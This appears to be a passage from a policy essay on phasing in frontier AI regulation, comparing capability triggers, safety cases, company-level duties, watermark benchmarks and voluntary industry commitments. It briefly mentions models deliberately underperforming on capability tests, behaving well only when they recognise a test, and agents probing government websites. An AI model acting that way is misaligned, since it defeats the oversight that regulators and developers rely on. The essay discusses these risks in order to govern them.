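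Pistillo proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can behave well only when tested. Developers would first agree on a list of these skills through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. National or international standards organisations would then turn the list into a formal standard, which company policies and laws could cite.

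A capability trigger, which depends on what the finished system can do, would catch improvements that the computing thresholds in current laws can miss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws are based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by training them on a larger scale. Developers now also let models reason for longer when somebody uses them, which adds nothing to the computing power used in the original training. Better software around a model can also make it more capable without more training.

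If a duty starts only when a model passes a capability test, a developer that runs the test itself can delay the expense by testing half-heartedly, and some models may deliberately underperform. The EU rejected a start date that depended on unfinished standards partly because companies could not plan for it, and a date set by a capability test is even harder to predict. A law could reduce both problems by applying the duty on a fixed date or when a model passes the test, whichever comes first.

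Pistillo also wants developers to make safety cases at set points in training and release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a law let training continue only after an outside body had accepted the safety case, a company that lacked evidence would have to stop training, whereas under an ordinary deadline the lack of evidence is a reason to give it more time. The company would therefore have a strong interest in finishing the tests.

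OpenAI imposed a looser condition on itself in September 2026. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. But OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough. A mandatory version would need an outsider with the expertise to challenge the developer's judgment and the authority to overrule it.

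### Duties on the company instead of the model

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments should regulate frontier AI firms instead of individual models. The duties could then cover every model a firm develops, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. Such a law would apply to a model that escaped during a test whether or not it was already "on the market", a question lawyers now debate in Europe.

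Audits of a single model can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its flagship product well but not a riskier internal version. Its customer interface may be secure while the servers that store the model are easy to break into. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

The trigger for company-level rules would probably be a company's size or spending, which an authority can check more easily than a model's abilities. But a small team can adapt a model that anyone can download. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of company-level rules, along with the risks that they favour established firms and turn into paperwork. The paper treats such rules as a foundation for more targeted measures. A sensible combination would make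 the company responsible for security and incident reporting at all times, and add stricter duties when one of its systems passes a capability test.

### Shared benchmarks before enforcement

The clearest timetable is for watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) proposes that standards bodies spend the first year combining existing research tests into one shared suite. Regulators could then set a pass mark, such as detecting at least 90 per cent of marked content after ordinary edits while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of unmarked content. Companies would submit their systems voluntarily at first. Enforcement in high-risk areas would probably take two to four years.

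Nemecek and colleagues showed that regulators could already apply such a pass mark. They tested about 500 marked outputs from each of four systems, with the detector set to flag roughly 1 per cent of unmarked content.

| Medium and system | Edit | Detected before edit | Detected after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% |
| Audio, AudioSeal | Faster playback | 100% | 2.8% |
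| Audio, AudioSeal | Added noise | 100% | 93.4% |
| Images, PixelSeal | Compression | 100% | 100% |
| Video, VideoSeal | Added noise | 100% | 97.8% |

On these figures, regulators could begin enforcement for images and video years before they do so for text. The text system fell short of 90 per cent even before anyone edited its output. The tests covered routine edits but not determined attempts to remove the mark. The image and video systems are openly available and may differ from those in commercial products.

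The EU has taken these steps in the opposite order. Its marking duty has applied to both old and new generators since December 2026, but the code of practice lets providers test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist. A provider with a weak text watermark can therefore claim to comply, and an authority would have no agreed benchmark to dispute the claim.

### Voluntary commitments as a first phase

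In September 2026, the AI industry's leaders asked for more regulation or promised to accept more scrutiny. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September. Such rules would not bind OpenAI or anyone else until legislators passed them into law.

Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). No authority can penalise either company if it later removes the evaluators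 or restricts what they see. The other two steps need the agreement of rivals and governments, and competition law might obstruct an agreement between companies to slow down.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

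Such promises can still be useful as a first phase. If six large companies hire auditors, more people will learn how to audit AI, which will reduce the shortage of assessors when a later law takes effect. The promises could also delay that law, because companies can point to them as evidence that it is unnecessary. Their usefulness depends largely on whether the companies publish enough for outsiders to compare the audits. A company that buys a three-week check and one that gives its auditor access for a year can both say they have kept the accord.

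### What eighteen months can cost

The specifications for driver's licences stayed much the same while states put off meeting them, but AI models may change a great deal during a similar delay. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It also reports the time horizon at 80 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four.

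Suppose a legislature requires audits eighteen months from now, and today's best model can complete one-hour tasks. With a doubling every four months, eighteen months contain 4.5 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of

2^4.5 ≈ 23

By the first audit, the best model can complete tasks that take a person 23 hours, or about three working days. Almost every new model would pass the original one-hour tasks, and auditors who used those tasks would miss whatever the longer ones made possible.

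This lead time is realistic. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and if the duty begins in January, the eighteen months began in July 2026. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, enough time for the length of task AI can complete to double four times, though task length matters less for software that ranks job applicants.

The factor of 23 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the increase about 70-fold. The 2019–2025 doubling time of about seven months would make it only sixfold. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the example's 23 hours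 is already above that limit. A model that completes tasks 23 times as long is also not necessarily 23 times as dangerous.

If legislators are worried about models that can complete eight-hour tasks, then on the same figures the best model would get from one hour to eight in three doublings, which would take 12 months at the faster pace and 21 months at the slower one. A duty set to start in 18 months would be six months late in the first case and three months early in the second. A duty triggered by a capability test would start at the right time in both cases, provided that someone ran the test honestly.

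A company can report incidents, keep logs, protect whistleblowers and secure its models however capable those models are and however fast they improve. Legislators have little reason to give these duties a long lead time, even if the tests for dangerous capabilities need another year.

### How the designs compare

The earlier cases suggest five practical questions to ask of any phased standard. The table gives rough answers for late 2026.

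| Design | Is the standard written? | Do assessors exist? | Would firms believe the penalty? | Can an authority observe a breach? | Can it recover from one breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards, then fines or licences | Mostly by the companies | A few | Fines, yes; losing a licence, less so | Only with inspections | Depends on the breach |
| Disclosure, reviews, then audits | Company frameworks, but no accepted audit criteria | For basic audits | Yes, if failure delays a release | Better at higher levels | Usually, if found before release |
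| Capability triggers | No | A few | Depends on the duty triggered | Only if outsiders can repeat the test | Not if the model has spread |
| Duties on companies | Partly | As for audits | Fines, yes | Yes, with access inside | Usually, except for theft |
| Safety cases before training continues | No agreed pass mark | Very few | Doubtful for a long halt | Hard if training is secret | Often, because the check comes early |
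| Watermarking | Research tests, but no legal pass mark | Laboratories could do it | Yes | Yes for images and video | Mostly |

Watermarking is the design best suited to phased enforcement because the test is simple and one unmarked picture does limited damage. It also addresses a smaller danger than most of the other designs. The designs aimed at catastrophic harm lack agreed tests, and Brundage and colleagues say no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist for frontier AI. An auditor can still check a company against its own promises, so audits could begin before the criteria are complete.

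*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the government institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up to test advanced models. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. None of the institutes had regulatory powers, so they could find a problem but could not order a company to fix it. A compulsory scheme would have to give that power to another body.

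Fines are a credible threat but may be too small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about the cost of a level 2 audit. If the state required audits and kept the same limit, a company that skipped one would save about $1 million and risk losing $1 million if caught, so the fine alone would not deter it. The EU's far larger fines could deter such a company if the Commission is willing to impose them.

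AI differs most from identity cards in how hard it is to recover from a breach. When an airport lets through one passenger with an old licence, usually no harm follows. Anderljung and colleagues give an example that was harder to undo. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Meta could not recall the copies, and fining whoever leaked them would not have brought them back.

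A regulator could therefore warn a company about a late report or an incomplete document, as truck inspectors did during the first months of the logbook rule. It should be much slower to tolerate an untested public release or weak security around a dangerous model. The severity of the first penalty should depend on whether the company can undo the breach, however new the standard is.

### A few very large firms

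TSA had to deal with the holders of 287 million licences and identity cards. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an authority can know each one, place evaluators there and ask questions after every incident. One skilled team could visit them all in a year. Frontier training also uses a great deal of computing power, which auditors can try to account for, although at the lower levels of assurance they mostly have to take the company's word for how it was used.

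A traveller turned away at the airport misses a flight, but if a government closed a leading AI developer, it might interrupt services that hospitals, banks and the government itself use. Many people would also ask whether foreign competitors would benefit. The developer knows this, so it may doubt a threat to close it. The EPA had the same difficulty with carmakers in the 1970s.

As in the waiting model, a threat of enforcement is easier to believe when only one firm has fallen behind, because customers can turn to its rivals. But with so few firms, one may supply a third of the market, and several may fall behind for the same technical reason. Large firms can also coordinate their lobbying more easily than small ones.

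The authority therefore needs sanctions between a fine and closure. It could hold back a company's next model while leaving existing products on sale, restrict a risky feature, or bar the company from new government contracts. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that a developer can interrupt training and stay in business. However, that pause was voluntary, and a company loses more when a regulator decides the timing.

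### The case against early rules

The main objection to proposals for quick action is that legislators may write a poor test into law. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could "risk ossification" and burden the research that would make AI safer. Brundage and colleagues add that companies tend to optimise for whatever a test measures, and that standards normally take years to update while AI changes within months.

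METR's time horizons show how quickly a capability measure can reach its limit. METR released version 1.1 of its measurements in January 2026, and by May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Within four months, a law that ranked models by time horizon would have had trouble placing this one.

A test can be less precise when it triggers a legal duty than when it ranks models. If the law imposes extra duties on any model with a horizon above eight hours, the test only has to show that the model has crossed that line, so a result of "at least 16 hours" is enough. Legislators can also put the goal in the law and let a technical body update the test. That body would need to publish its changes and its members' financial interests, because whoever controls the test in effect controls when the duties apply.

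The argument for waiting is therefore strong against laws that name a particular benchmark or computing threshold and are hard to amend. It is much weaker against requirements for incident reporting, security or auditor access, which don't depend on mature capability tests. Few people will pay to develop audit methods until a law or a customer demands audits, so waiting also prolongs the lack of methods used to justify it.

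### Evidence and analogy

Direct evidence supports a few features of these proposals. The watermarking tests show that a numerical pass mark is workable and that some media are more ready than others. Level 1 assessments are feasible, since outside evaluators have already done them, but nobody has shown that they reduce harm. The truck and payment cases give limited support for publishing end dates and attaching conditions to extra time.

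Other features of the proposals rest on analogies with other fields. The claim that reviews would make AI companies more compliant draws on studies of how employees elsewhere behave when they expect an audit. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers understand how their systems fail better than AI developers understand how theirs do. The idea of requiring a licence to train a model draws on aviation and pathogen research. The proposals give no example of a legal duty that began when an AI model passed a capability test.

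Identity and security standards are also an imperfect guide for frontier AI, which lacks a settled specification. Officials could tell whether a driver's licence complied by looking at it, and defence contractors had a finished standard. Delay in those cases mostly prolonged a known risk, but with AI it may let a new one develop.

Enforcing one requirement can leave or create risks elsewhere, and this lesson probably carries over to AI. Truck drivers kept more accurate logs and then drove less safely, because inspectors had made one kind of violation harder without removing the pressure behind it. Nemecek and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years until an independent group tested them on the road. An AI developer could similarly satisfy an audit of its public models while taking more risks with internal ones, which is a good reason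 to audit the whole company.

Researchers will find it hard to measure whether these proposals work. There are only five or ten frontier developers, and they differ from one another and change quickly, so researchers cannot make the statistical comparisons that were possible for truck carriers. Regulators will have to learn more like air-accident investigators do, by examining each failure closely and publishing what they find.
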